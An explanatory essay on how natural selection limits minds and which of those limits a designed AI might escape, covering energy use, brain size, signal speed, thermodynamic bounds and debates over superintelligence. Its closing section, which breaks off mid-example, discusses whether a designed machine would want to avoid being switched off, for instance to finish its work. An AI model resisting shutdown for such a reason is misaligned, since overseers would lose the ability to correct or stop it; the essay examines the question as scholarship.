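# Artificial minds and the constraints of natural selection

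## What natural selection imposes on a mind, and what design might remove

Natural selection shaped every mind that existed before people built computers. Worms, crows and humans have very different brains, but their ancestors all lived long enough to reproduce, and that history influenced how large their brains are, how much energy those brains use, and what the animals fear and want. An artificial mind, meaning a machine that learns, reasons or acts towards goals, has no such ancestry, or has it only indirectly, through the people who made it. Some limits on natural minds follow from the laws of physics and apply to any mind, but others may be accidents of descent that a designer could leave out. Telling the two apart requires a fairly exact account of natural selection.

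### How selection works

The most familiar short statement of natural selection is in Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Individuals in a population vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and these differences are heritable, so parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who do so too. While all three conditions hold, the population changes without anyone having to choose anything.

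The conditions for natural selection are minimal. Any mechanism of inheritance will do, including teaching as well as genes. Resources need not be scarce. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, its share of the population still rises. The things that reproduce need not be alive, either. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, copied themselves with the help of an enzyme. When the experimenters added a substance that hinders copying, ordinary strands doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes.

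The medium ground finches of Daphne Major, a tiny island in the Galápagos, meet all three conditions. Their beaks vary in size, and large-beaked parents have large-beaked young. During a drought in 1977, many plants produced few seeds or none, and the finch population fell from about 1,400 birds to a few hundred, according to the Open University. According to *Every inch a finch* (Bell, 2015), the small, soft seeds ran out first, so birds whose beaks could crack large, hard ones had the advantage. When the population recovered, its average beak was larger than before the drought.

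Lewontin's three conditions do not quite guarantee evolutionary change. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) describes cases where all three hold and the population does not change. Suppose individuals of middling height leave the most offspring, but some of those offspring are tall and others short. These offspring can exactly replace the tall and short individuals that selection removes, so the mix of heights stays the same. Godfrey-Smith concludes that the standard formulation is an approximation, though a good one in most cases. He also sees no theoretical importance for biology in the distinction between natural selection and artificial selection, in which people decide which variants reproduce. The distinction matters more for the study of built minds, because people can look ahead when they decide.

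### What selection cannot do

Natural selection has no foresight, the ability to predict what a change of design will do before anyone tries it. On Daphne Major, a drought had favoured finches with large beaks, but heavy rain in 1983 made plants with small, soft seeds flourish, and the advantage passed to small beaks. *Fluctuating selection* (Bell, 2010) reports that within a few years the finches were more or less back where they had started. Selection during the drought could not have prepared them for the rain. Bell explains that selection can only alter the mix of genotypes that the previous generation left behind, so a population always trails its environment.

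Selection must also work by modifying what already exists. In *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), the French biologist François Jacob likened it to a tinkerer rather than an engineer, who has a plan and need not start from an older structure. In a passage quoted in the mailing-list post *Evolution as tinkerer, not engineer*, Jacob notes that the electric bulb does not derive from the candle. Few features of living things are new in that way. According to *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024), the fruit fly genome is 60 per cent homologous to the human one, as one would expect if each new acquisition builds on a former one. Old parts become hard to alter because so much comes to depend on them.

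The human appendix may be stuck at what biologists call a local optimum, where every small change makes matters worse. It easily becomes infected, and before surgery was available the infection was often fatal, so people without an appendix would probably have done better. But a smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a larger one. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, suggest that the organ persists because selection would have to shrink it gradually, and each step would increase the risk. A surgeon can plan for a body with no appendix and remove the whole organ at once.

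Selection is slow even when it can reach an improvement. Let *p* be the fraction of a population that carries a helpful mutation and *s* the advantage it confers. In the simplest model, the odds of carrying it, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow by a factor of about 1 + *s* in each generation. For the mutation to spread from one carrier in 10,000 to half the population, the odds must grow 9,999-fold, which takes roughly ln(9,999)/*s*, or 9.2/*s*, generations. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent, that is 9,200 generations. Bostrom and Sandberg give the same figure and put it at 230,000 years for humans. An advantage of 10 per cent still needs 2,300 years. By contrast, a manufacturer can fit a better part to every unit in the next production run.

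Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, so intelligence spreads only as far as it helps with that. Brains use a lot of energy (the human brain takes about a fifth of the body's supply), and they stay small where thinking does little to help an animal reproduce. Bostrom and Sandberg mention bats that hunt in open places, whose brains are small for their bodies. The intelligence of the cleverest animal is therefore poor evidence of how intelligent a mind can be.

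### Four sources of limits

A limit on a natural mind can have any of four sources, and whether a built mind escapes it depends on which.

Physical limits apply to any mind, however it came about. A mind with unlimited computing power could solve any problem by trying every possible answer, but the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy points out in *The Universe of Minds* (2014) that no physical mind has such power. Biological and silicon minds must therefore both use shortcuts and accept answers that are good enough.

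An engineering limit depends on the materials, methods and knowledge available at the time, so it can last less than a decade or for centuries. For example, a working copy of a human brain, neuron by neuron, would break no known law of physics, but builders cannot make one because they cannot record a whole living brain in enough detail and do not know how much detail is enough.

Selective constraints exist because a mind's ancestors had to survive and reproduce. For example, walking upright restricts the width of the human birth canal, which long restricted the size of a newborn's head and therefore how much the brain could grow before birth. Computers are not born, so this constraint does not apply to them.

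Strategic constraints arise because other agents compete with a mind, exploit it or bargain with it. Bostrom and Sandberg speculate that humans are not more compassionate because, in ancestral times, a very compassionate person made less credible threats and spared enemies who later came back. These disadvantages come from dealing with other agents rather than from having evolved, so a bargaining program that everyone knows will never retaliate also invites exploitation. The fact that a trait evolved in natural minds therefore doesn't mean that built minds will lack it.

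A single feature can have several of these sources at once, and then removing one of them need not remove the feature.

### Why have we not already evolved to be that way?

Bostrom and Sandberg offer a method for deciding when people can hope to improve on evolution through human enhancement. They define an enhancement as an intervention that raises some part of a person's functioning above its normal healthy state or adds a new capacity. They call their test the evolutionary optimality challenge. If a drug that promises better memory would be an improvement, for example, they ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If nobody can answer, the drug probably has a hidden drawback. They identify three kinds of good answer.

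Some evolutionary tradeoffs have changed because people no longer live in the environment to which evolution fitted the human body. Extra brain growth in infancy would have required calories that ancestral mothers and babies often did not have. Where food is plentiful and surgeons can perform caesarean sections, the benefits of that growth might outweigh the drawbacks.

*Value discordance.* People want things other than the largest possible number of descendants. Contraception is the obvious example, since it serves its users well but lowers their reproductive success, the only standard by which selection operates. Someone who uses this answer to justify raising mathematical ability, for instance, should be able to say how the change would have reduced reproduction, and should then judge that effect acceptable. Otherwise the reduction may come from something nobody has thought of, such as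 a serious side effect.

Evolutionary restrictions are limits on what selection can produce, whatever the benefits. Cells build with proteins, in water, using weak chemical forces. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about twenty times the energy that the cell's usual fuel molecule releases, so no animal has diamond teeth. High-performance silicon chips are about as unlikely to grow in a skull. The appendix and the slow spread of good mutations also result from such limits. Bostrom and Sandberg caution that if evolution could have reached an engineer's result by another route, we still have to explain why it did not, even if it could not have used the engineer's means.

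They devised all this for changes to human beings, and the sections that follow extend it to built minds. The question is then why no mind without a given limit ever evolved, if such a mind would be better. The three answers carry over quite well. A machine can draw on resources that no animal had, its builders can want something other than offspring from it, and they can use materials that cells cannot make. When none of these answers fits, removing the limit would probably have a drawback for any mind, which suggests that the limit is physical or strategic.

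Much of Bostrom and Sandberg's optimism about human enhancement comes from starting with a working human. They compare enhancement to fitting new wheels to a car, which takes far less skill than designing one. The builder of an artificial mind, however, may have no working mind to start from. In that case, an answer to the evolutionary optimality challenge explains why nature's failure to produce something is weak evidence against it, but leaves open whether anyone knows how to make it.

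The other difficulty is competition. Bostrom and Sandberg count the peacock's tail among evolutionary restrictions. The tail is a burdensome ornament, but no single male can give it up, because peahens would pass him over. The species would probably do better with a less burdensome signal, but it could get there only if all the birds changed together. An engineer who released one short-tailed peacock among the others would run into the same problem. A designer can therefore remove this restriction only by controlling the whole population, and a company that releases one AI system into a market full of rivals does not have that control.

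### The space of possible minds

Natural selection may be able to reach only some of the possible minds. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, describes how widely minds could vary. He writes that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He imagines a map of every possible mind, on which all humans fit into a tiny dot because members of one sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much. Larger regions around the dot hold minds that might develop from human ones, and the rest of the map holds minds with no kinship to humans.

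He warns that people who feel sure what any mind would do have usually imagined themselves in its place. Even among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits, there are about 2 to the power of a trillion possible descriptions. A claim that all these minds do a certain thing has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one does it has that many chances to be true.

The huge number of possible minds is a sound warning against generalising about all of them, but it is a weaker objection than it appears. Most strings of a trillion bits describe no mind at all. A large number of cases also doesn't threaten a generalisation that has a reason behind it. For example, no mind sends signals faster than light, however many minds there are. Large numbers of minds are also easy to generate. Yampolskiy proves that the set of minds is infinite by taking one mind with a favourite number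 and repeatedly replacing that number with the next. The proof is valid, but the minds it generates don't differ in any way that people would care about.

The picture also does not show which of these minds anyone can build. Yampolskiy describes a procedure that would eventually list them all by going through the whole numbers in order, treating each as a program, and keeping those that encode a mind. But a theorem of computer science rules out any general method for deciding whether a program has a property of that sort. He proposes limiting the checking time to get around this, but the limit would wrongly discard some slow minds.

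The map of possible minds doesn't show which minds are likely to be built. That depends on what builders know, want and can afford, and all three may keep their designs close to human minds. Yampolskiy observes that the minds engineers have designed occupy only a tiny region of the map, and his list of the main kinds includes brain emulations and architectures inspired by biology.

### What "designed from scratch" would require

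Writers on AI often speak of minds designed from scratch, a phrase that needs a stricter meaning than it usually gets. A contributor to Edge's *What scientific term or concept ought to be more widely known?* (2017) imagines an engineer with a blank slate, an unlimited range of materials and a blueprint drawn up in advance. No engineer has unlimited materials, but the other two conditions, applied to a mind, mean roughly that its builders do not copy its structure from a brain or take its knowledge or goals from records of what evolved minds have said and done. They also know beforehand what each part will do, so they never have to produce many variants and keep the best.

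Hardly any real system passes this test. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) lists things evolution lacked when it produced the human brain, including a designer, an objective function (a formula that scores performance) and a training pipeline. A modern AI system typically has all of these and still fails the test. Large language models learn from text that people wrote, and their makers discover much of what a model can do only by trying it. A pocket calculator comes far closer to passing, but few people would call it a mind.

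A machine can also meet the standard in one part and miss it in another. For example, a computer may run on transistors, which no animal has evolved, but express itself in English, which it got from humans.

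## The human brain and the data centre

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses roughly 20 watts, less than a laptop. The largest data centres, which are buildings full of computers with their own power and cooling equipment, can draw tens of millions of times as much. Comparing the two helps show where the brain's limits come from, because a limit set by physics should appear in both.

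### Energy

The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses 20 per cent of its energy. In newborns it uses 60 per cent, as Bostrom and Sandberg note, so mother and child compete for calories. According to *Information Thermodynamics*, the brain's energy use is directly proportional to its number of neurons. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) summarises the expensive-tissue hypothesis, one account of how human ancestors met the brain's growing demand for energy. Under this hypothesis, a richer diet allowed the gut to shrink, and the energy the gut no longer used went to the brain.

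Natural selection is the main reason the human brain runs on only 20 watts. No law of physics sets that limit, but an ancestor whose brain used more energy would have starved sooner unless the extra thought brought in extra food. Klotz argues that a large brain is a permanent drain in a stable, predictable environment, and points out that horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence. A data centre's owners can buy more electricity as long as it is available and they expect to recover the cost.

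A data centre does not necessarily get more out of each unit of energy than a brain does. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3,150 kilowatt-hours by age 18. Meta reported in its model card (2024) that training Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, took 30.84 million hours on chips rated at 700 watts each. At full power, the chips would have used about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, roughly 6,900 times as much as the brain. The largest training runs since then have probably used more.

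This comparison is a poor measure of efficiency, and some of its errors favour the brain while others favour the model. Meta's figure leaves out cooling, networking and abandoned trial runs, while the brain's leaves out the rest of the body, which a child needs in order to learn. A newborn also starts with a brain shaped by more than half a billion years of selection, and the 3,150 kilowatt-hours exclude the energy its ancestors used. But Meta can copy the finished model to many machines and spread the training energy over all of them, whereas each new child's brain needs another 3,150 kilowatt-hours. The two also learn different things. The model was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but it did not learn physical skills such as walking.

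### The size of the head

The birth canal limited how much a brain could grow before birth. More of the growth could have happened afterwards, but Bostrom and Sandberg note that a longer period of immaturity was much riskier for ancestral families than it is now. A somewhat larger head would also not have made a great difference on its own. Among people, brain size correlates with cognitive ability at about 0.33, so it accounts for about a ninth of the variation.

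Natural selection limits the size of the human brain, while the builder of a data centre can add another hall. But signals have to travel further in a larger machine, as they do in a larger brain.

### Signal speed

The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal crosses 10 centimetres of brain in one millisecond. In that time, light travels about 200 kilometres through an optical fibre. Nerves are slower because an impulse travels by opening ion channels, protein pores in the fibre's membrane, one stretch after another, and each stretch has to charge the next. Thicker fibres and fatty insulation speed up the impulse, but they take up room in the skull. In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, the blogger Kaura suggests that signals in a sufficiently complex brain would eventually become too slow for an animal living in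 the wild.

The speed of light in a vacuum, the physical limit for any signal, is three million times the speed of signals in the fastest nerves. A signal can cross a data centre one kilometre long in about five microseconds, not counting delays in switches.

Five microseconds is short compared with the millisecond or so a neuron takes to fire, but long for a chip that completes a few billion steps a second. At two billion steps a second, light in fibre travels 10 centimetres in one step, which is also how far the fastest nerve signal travels while a neuron fires. A mind that ran at the full speed of its chips, and whose parts had to exchange signals in as few steps as those of a brain, could therefore be no larger than a brain. Because light in fibre travels faster than nerve signals, designers can make a mind larger or faster than a brain, but increasing one limits the other.

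### Noise in small neurons

Smaller neurons would let selection pack more of them into the same skull and shorten the distances between them. Heat limits how small they can be, because the constant jostling of molecules makes ion channels open and close partly at random. In a thick nerve fibre, or axon, this randomness averages out over thousands of channels, but in a very thin one a few stray openings can start an impulse that carries no message. *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* cites a lower limit of 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres on the diameter of an axon that can signal reliably. Axons just above that limit are still noisy. Conduction was reliable above 0.5 micrometres in the simulations in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, while *Solving difficult problems creatively* puts the diameter at which the noise stops mattering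 at one micrometre. Larger neurons are also faster, but they use more energy.

The bodies of neurons have a similar problem. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information* reports that model compartments less than 5 micrometres across fired spontaneously more than ten times a second, and that the rate rose to thirty times a second below 2 micrometres. Compartments that small would also lack room for enough mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, to power this firing. Kaura says the neurons of the human cortex are already close to such limits.

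Thermal noise affects every material, but the minimum axon diameter of about a tenth of a micrometre comes from building with protein channels. Transistors are much smaller. Engineers protect them from thermal noise by running them at voltages far above the random fluctuations, and they add spare bits to memory so that the machine can detect and correct errors. Both measures use energy, which is one reason chips use so much more than the laws of physics require.

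### Landauer's bound

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. Erasure sets a bit that could be 0 or 1 to 0, which reduces its disorder. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much disorder as the bit loses. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum heat is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The same physical limit applies to neurons and transistors.

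Estimates of how close the brain comes to the Landauer bound differ enormously. *Brain activity and cognition* cites work by Laughlin and colleagues on blowflies, which process visual information at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules a bit, some 17 million times the bound. In *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, Ma and Guo (2026) estimate that the human brain uses only 1.26 times the bound. They simulate groups of neurons arranged in spheres, estimate from the results that a whole brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and compare that with the power they assign to computing and communication, roughly 3 of the brain's 20 watts.

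Ma and Guo's result implies that a brain erases about 8 × 10²⁰ bits per second, but nobody has observed erasure at anything like that rate. The number depends on how much information their simulated spheres could process, and the same model gives the brain a thousand times more storage than earlier estimates did. The blowfly figure is the safer guide, although it covers only one task in one insect, and energy use varies between brain regions and types of neuron. The figure also fits what biologists know of real neural networks, whose noise and redundancy waste a lot of energy.

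Chips also use far more energy than Landauer's bound, by a margin that depends on the operation. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. Per bit, the addition uses about 200,000 times the bound and the fetching nearly seven billion times. The chip's arithmetic therefore uses less energy per bit than the fly's vision, while its memory access uses several hundred times more. The comparison with the fly is rough, because a bit of information about a scene is not the same as a digit in a register.

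Landauer's bound does not currently limit chips, which engineers could make several orders of magnitude more energy-efficient before reaching it. In principle, reversible computing could get below the bound because it avoids erasing information, but *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* considers this unlikely to work at the speeds that ordinary processors need.

### What limits a data centre

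An AI data centre drawing 946 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would use as much power as 47 million human brains. In 2023, *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* used Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, as its reference point. Frontier drew 21 megawatts. The paper argued that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, would need much more energy on present-day chips than civilisation can supply.

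A 946-megawatt data centre would use 45 times as much power as the Frontier supercomputer, but that alone would not show whether a superintelligence could run on it. The weakness of the 2023 argument is that it depends on an estimate of how much computation a superintelligence would need. According to the paper itself, computer operations per second may be the wrong measure of a nervous system's work.

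Nearly all of a data centre's power ends up as heat. Blood carries away the brain's 20 watts, but a current AI chip gives off about a kilowatt from an area smaller than a playing card, and operators increasingly use pumped liquid to cool it. Removing the heat from 946 megawatts by evaporation alone would take about 400 litres of water every second.

A data centre needs chips as well as electricity. If each chip takes 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 946 megawatts will run about 630,000 of them. Few factories can make such chips or the fast memory that goes with them, and a new factory takes years to build, so an owner with the money and electricity may still have to wait for chips.

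Moving data to and from memory limits what the chips can do once they are running. If a one-kilowatt chip had to fetch both numbers from memory for every addition, at 1.3 nanojoules per addition, it could do fewer than 800 billion additions a second. With the numbers already in place, it could do about 50,000 trillion on the same power. Designers therefore keep numbers close to the circuits that use them and try to use each number many times.

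The brain's large volume of white matter, its long-distance wiring, suggests that it faces the same pressure to reduce communication. Moving information takes energy in any material, so this limit has a physical basis, although its present size depends on engineering. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* proposes borrowing a solution from the brain's dendrites, the branched fibres through which a neuron receives its inputs. Dendrites can do some of the processing locally, and artificial networks with a similar feature would have less to send.

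### Lifespan and copying

A healthy brain outlasts the computers in a data centre, which operators usually replace within several years. But it rarely works for more than a century, and most of what it learned is lost when it dies. Many human ancestors died young from infection, violence or hunger, so genes that would have kept a very old brain healthy brought few extra descendants and were only weakly selected for. Short lives also reduced the value of intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) observe in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that the sooner an animal is likely to die, the less time it has to benefit from a greater ability to learn.

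A trained neural network is a long list of numbers, and it can outlast the machine it runs on because its owners can copy the list to another. Brains cannot be copied this way. What a person learns is stored largely in the strengths of some 400 trillion connections, and the body has no organ that could read those strengths or write them into another brain. Genes do not carry what a person learns either. No law of physics forbids copying a brain. Of Bostrom and Sandberg's three answers, the inability to do so falls under restrictions on what selection could make, whereas plentiful electricity is a changed tradeoff.

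People teach by talking, and speech conveys only a few tens of bits a second. Meta's Llama model with 405 billion parameters occupies about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits per parameter. Reciting it at 40 bits a second would take about 5,000 years, while a link that carries 100 gigabits a second can copy it in just over a minute. The copy works only in a network of the same design, so not every pair of machines has this advantage. Fast copying also creates a problem that brains do not have, since a thief who gets into the system can copy the model just as quickly.

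### Tradeoffs and the human level

Kevin Kelly, an American technology writer, doubts that a machine free of such limits would be far more intelligent than people. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his site The Technium, he argues that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities rather than a single quantity. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other respects. Every mind has to trade some abilities against others, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. Kelly asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" and sees no evidence that the limit of intelligence lies far beyond humans.

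The neuroscientist Erik Hoel expanded the argument in *superintelligence is a free lunch* (first published in 2017), on his site The Intrinsic Perspective. He draws on David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, the theorems state that every learning algorithm does equally well on average over all possible learning tasks.

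Suppose, for example, that a program sees two binary digits and has to guess a third. There are eight possible sequences. A program that always repeats the second digit is right for 000, 100, 011 and 111. A program that always guesses the opposite of the second digit is right for the other four. Every other rule also scores four out of eight, because each opening pair can be followed by 0 or 1, and any guess matches only one of them.

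The tie depends on counting all eight sequences equally. If digits usually repeat, the program that expects repetition will win most of the time and lose only on rare sequences. The real world has regularities of this sort. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky points out that human brains still function on the Moon, where none of our ancestors lived, because learning from past experience works there too. Humans would do badly in a universe whose future had no describable relation to its past, but machines will not have to compete with them in such a universe.

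Hoel accepts that the theorems cover every possible problem without regard to how likely each is. He therefore relies on a looser principle, that an improvement in one respect brings a loss in another. He argues by analogy that no organism could be fitter than every specialist in every environment, withstanding more than a tardigrade, dividing faster than a bacterium and hunting better than a pack of orcas. He thinks a superintelligence is impossible for the same reason.

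The analogy rules out a mind that is best at everything, but a mind could fall well short of that and still be far more capable than a human. One reader commented beneath the essay that the theorems have not stopped humans from outdoing lizards at a huge variety of problems. The same reader compared the argument to claiming that no machine can be superhumanly fast because speed has a limit, although that limit, the speed of light, is far above human running speed.

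Hoel's measure of intelligence is also hard to reconcile with his use of the theorems. He takes it from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who add up an agent's performance over all possible problems but give simple problems more weight. When some problems count for more than others, algorithms no longer have to score equally overall. His other evidence was that a neural network trained for one task did poorly at the next, but in a later note he acknowledges that single agents now do well across multiple tasks. He now expects "human-equivalent" general AI within his lifetime, though he still thinks a true superintelligence is impossible.

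Kaura replied directly to both men, arguing that human brains use resources for many things a built mind can do without, so a designer can give up a lot before losing anything useful. Cells must stay alive through small changes in temperature, acidity and oxygen. Neurons need redundancy to cope with chemical noise. Much of human thought serves to win allies and mates, and being likeable may help a person more than solving the problem would.

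Kaura also questions Hoel's assumption that mental abilities trade off against one another. Among most people, these abilities are positively correlated, and the rare savants with one extraordinary gift are not always weaker in other areas. Where two abilities do conflict, a machine might switch between modes as the task requires, which people can do only to a limited degree.

The reply shows that the human level is unlikely to be a general ceiling, since it reflects limits from food supplies, pelvises and protein channels that don't apply to a computer. It is less convincing as an estimate of how much a designer would gain, because some things, including memory access, take more resources in a built mind than in a brain. Kaura's list of biological burdens also includes the need to cooperate with similar brains, but this constraint is partly strategic, so a machine that has to deal with other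 capable agents will still need to spend effort on understanding them.

Much of Kelly's case survives. Tradeoffs remain, as Kaura concedes, and a specialised program will often do its one job more efficiently than a general one. Some limits apply to any mind. A reader of Kaura's post mentions that sorting *N* items takes on the order of *N* log *N* operations, and that any learner can extract only so much from noisy data of a given size. Kelly similarly argues that nobody can work out how cells age by thinking harder about the existing literature, because the answer depends on experiments, and experiments on living things take time. These constraints mean that a much faster mind would not make discoveries at a proportionally faster rate, though they do not show that the limit is near human ability.

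There could also be a limit on general intelligence that nobody has yet proved. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* finds the no-free-lunch theorems uninteresting, since a mind that did well in almost all environments would be enough, but asks whether a stronger theorem might show that even such a mind is very hard to achieve. Human institutions combine many minds and computers and still have blind spots. This is at most weak evidence of such a limit, since institutions fail for many ordinary reasons, such as bad incentives.

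### What evolution's success tells engineers

If human intelligence is not an upper limit, its existence may be a reason for optimism about building artificial minds. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both argued, roughly, that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, and engineers can do many things better than evolution can, engineers will probably produce it too. Moravec compares the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before anyone built an aeroplane.

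Shulman and Bostrom identify a hidden premise, that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. They suggest that the path from simple nervous systems to human brains may be smooth, so that most planets with life end up with intelligent inhabitants, or so difficult that only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ succeeds. In either case, everyone who evolves to ask the question will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet. Because of this observation selection effect, human existence does not by itself show that human intelligence was easy to evolve.

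How much it shows depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some group, here the people whom God created. Heads and tails start out equally likely. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a one in a hundred chance if it landed tails, so learning that you are in one of those rooms raises the probability of heads to 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers.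 This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, and learning it brings the odds back to even.

The self-indication assumption favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily so strongly that fossil evidence hardly matters. If intelligence evolves easily, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so the assumption multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by the same factor. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who accepts the assumption should then bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one. Anyone who accepts it must also be certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, provided that the idea had any finite chance of being true to begin with. Readers who cannot accept these conclusions need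 evidence that does not depend on the assumption.

Under self-sampling, with evolved intelligent beings as the group, the mere fact that humans exist favours neither possibility. But the selection effect applies only to the steps that led to humans, so clever animals on other branches of the tree of life still count as evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and resembled a tiny worm, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved their intelligence separately. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

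These animals make it unlikely that evolving a crow's brain from a primitive nervous system was extremely hard, but the steps before and after may have been. In slides on the same argument, Shulman allows that the step from a crow or chimpanzee to a human may have been hard, or that the wormlike ancestor from which all these animals inherited their nerve cells may by luck have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend. The absence of a second species with human abilities is only weak evidence that the step to humans was hard, since the first such species may have prevented others from arising.

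Timing provides further evidence. Suppose intelligence requires several successive steps, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compares this to picking several locks by trial and error within one hour. Some locks would take ten or a hundred hours on average, but the few people who finish in time spend about equally long on each of these hard locks and have about that much time left at the end.

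Life on Earth has had roughly four billion years and has perhaps one billion left, which suggests a handful of hard steps rather than hundreds. Hanson calculates that with seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of the planets that produce intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. By similar reasoning, at most one hard step is likely to fall within the six million years since human and chimpanzee ancestors separated. However, if some kind of nervous system always evolves quickly but most kinds can never support human intelligence, intelligence could be very rare without affecting the timing.

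From the same dates, the physicist Brandon Carter drew the gloomier conclusion that intelligence typically takes much longer than a planet's habitable lifetime to evolve, and that Earth was lucky. If it typically arose much faster, he reasoned, it would be odd that it took most of that lifetime here. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this counts against intelligence being very easy to evolve, but find that the evidence as a whole moderately supports the view that it was not extremely hard to evolve once nervous systems existed. The later part of the history matters most to engineers, because they have electricity and do not need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell, however lucky its origin may have been.

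Whether engineers could create a mind by simulating evolution is a separate question. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed to simulate every neuron that has taken part in evolution. They start with 10¹⁹ insects at 100,000 neurons each and multiply by ten to include other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years. To repeat this in one year, a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on the detail of the simulation. (The inputs they list seem to put the lower end nearer 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶, and they judged that even another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

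Engineers would not have to repeat all of evolution. Much of natural selection is unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding such waste would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

The builders of large AI models have not tried to replay evolution. Meta reported using about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B. A year at 10³¹ operations a second comes to about 3 × 10³⁸, some thirteen orders of magnitude more. The model lacks some human abilities, so this gap overstates how much computation was saved. The model also learned from text written by evolved minds, so the relatively small amount of computation used to train it does not show how hard the search would be for builders with no such minds to learn from.

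## A designed machine that can rewrite its own goal

Natural selection made animals want to live. A machine designed without that process may not care whether anyone switches it off.

### Intelligence without a survival instinct

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, defended this view in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argue that people expect intelligent machines to want power because intelligence and dominance went together among our primate ancestors. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. This ability does not supply the goal, any more than horns make an animal want to fight. Natural selection built a drive to survive into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms, but the builders of an AI system can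 give it whatever goal they like.

Their evidence comes from other clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and their females do not seek dominance either. These comparisons suggest that the drive to dominate comes from competition for mates rather than from intelligence. They provide little evidence about the drive to survive, since female elephants avoid death just as males do, and every animal in the comparison evolved.

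Zador and LeCun make it plausible that a designed machine would not value survival for its own sake. But it might still want to survive for another reason, to finish its work, for example. That depends on whether it keeps the goal its builders gave it, and some writers doubt that it would.

### A puzzle-solver that stops solving puzzles

Menezes (2016) had already gone further than Zador and LeCun, arguing in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* that a designed superintelligence would lack a drive to survive and would eventually do nothing.

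His example is a sliding-block puzzle, a grid of nine cells with eight numbered tiles and one gap. A tile next to the gap can slide into it, and the aim is to put the numbers in order. The machine that solves it has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, which the machine then tries to make as high as possible. After *n* moves, the score is:

- 100 − *n* if the tiles are in order
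- −*n* if they are not

The machine loses a point for each move, so unnecessary moves lower its score. If the tiles start two moves away from the solution, the best possible score is 98.

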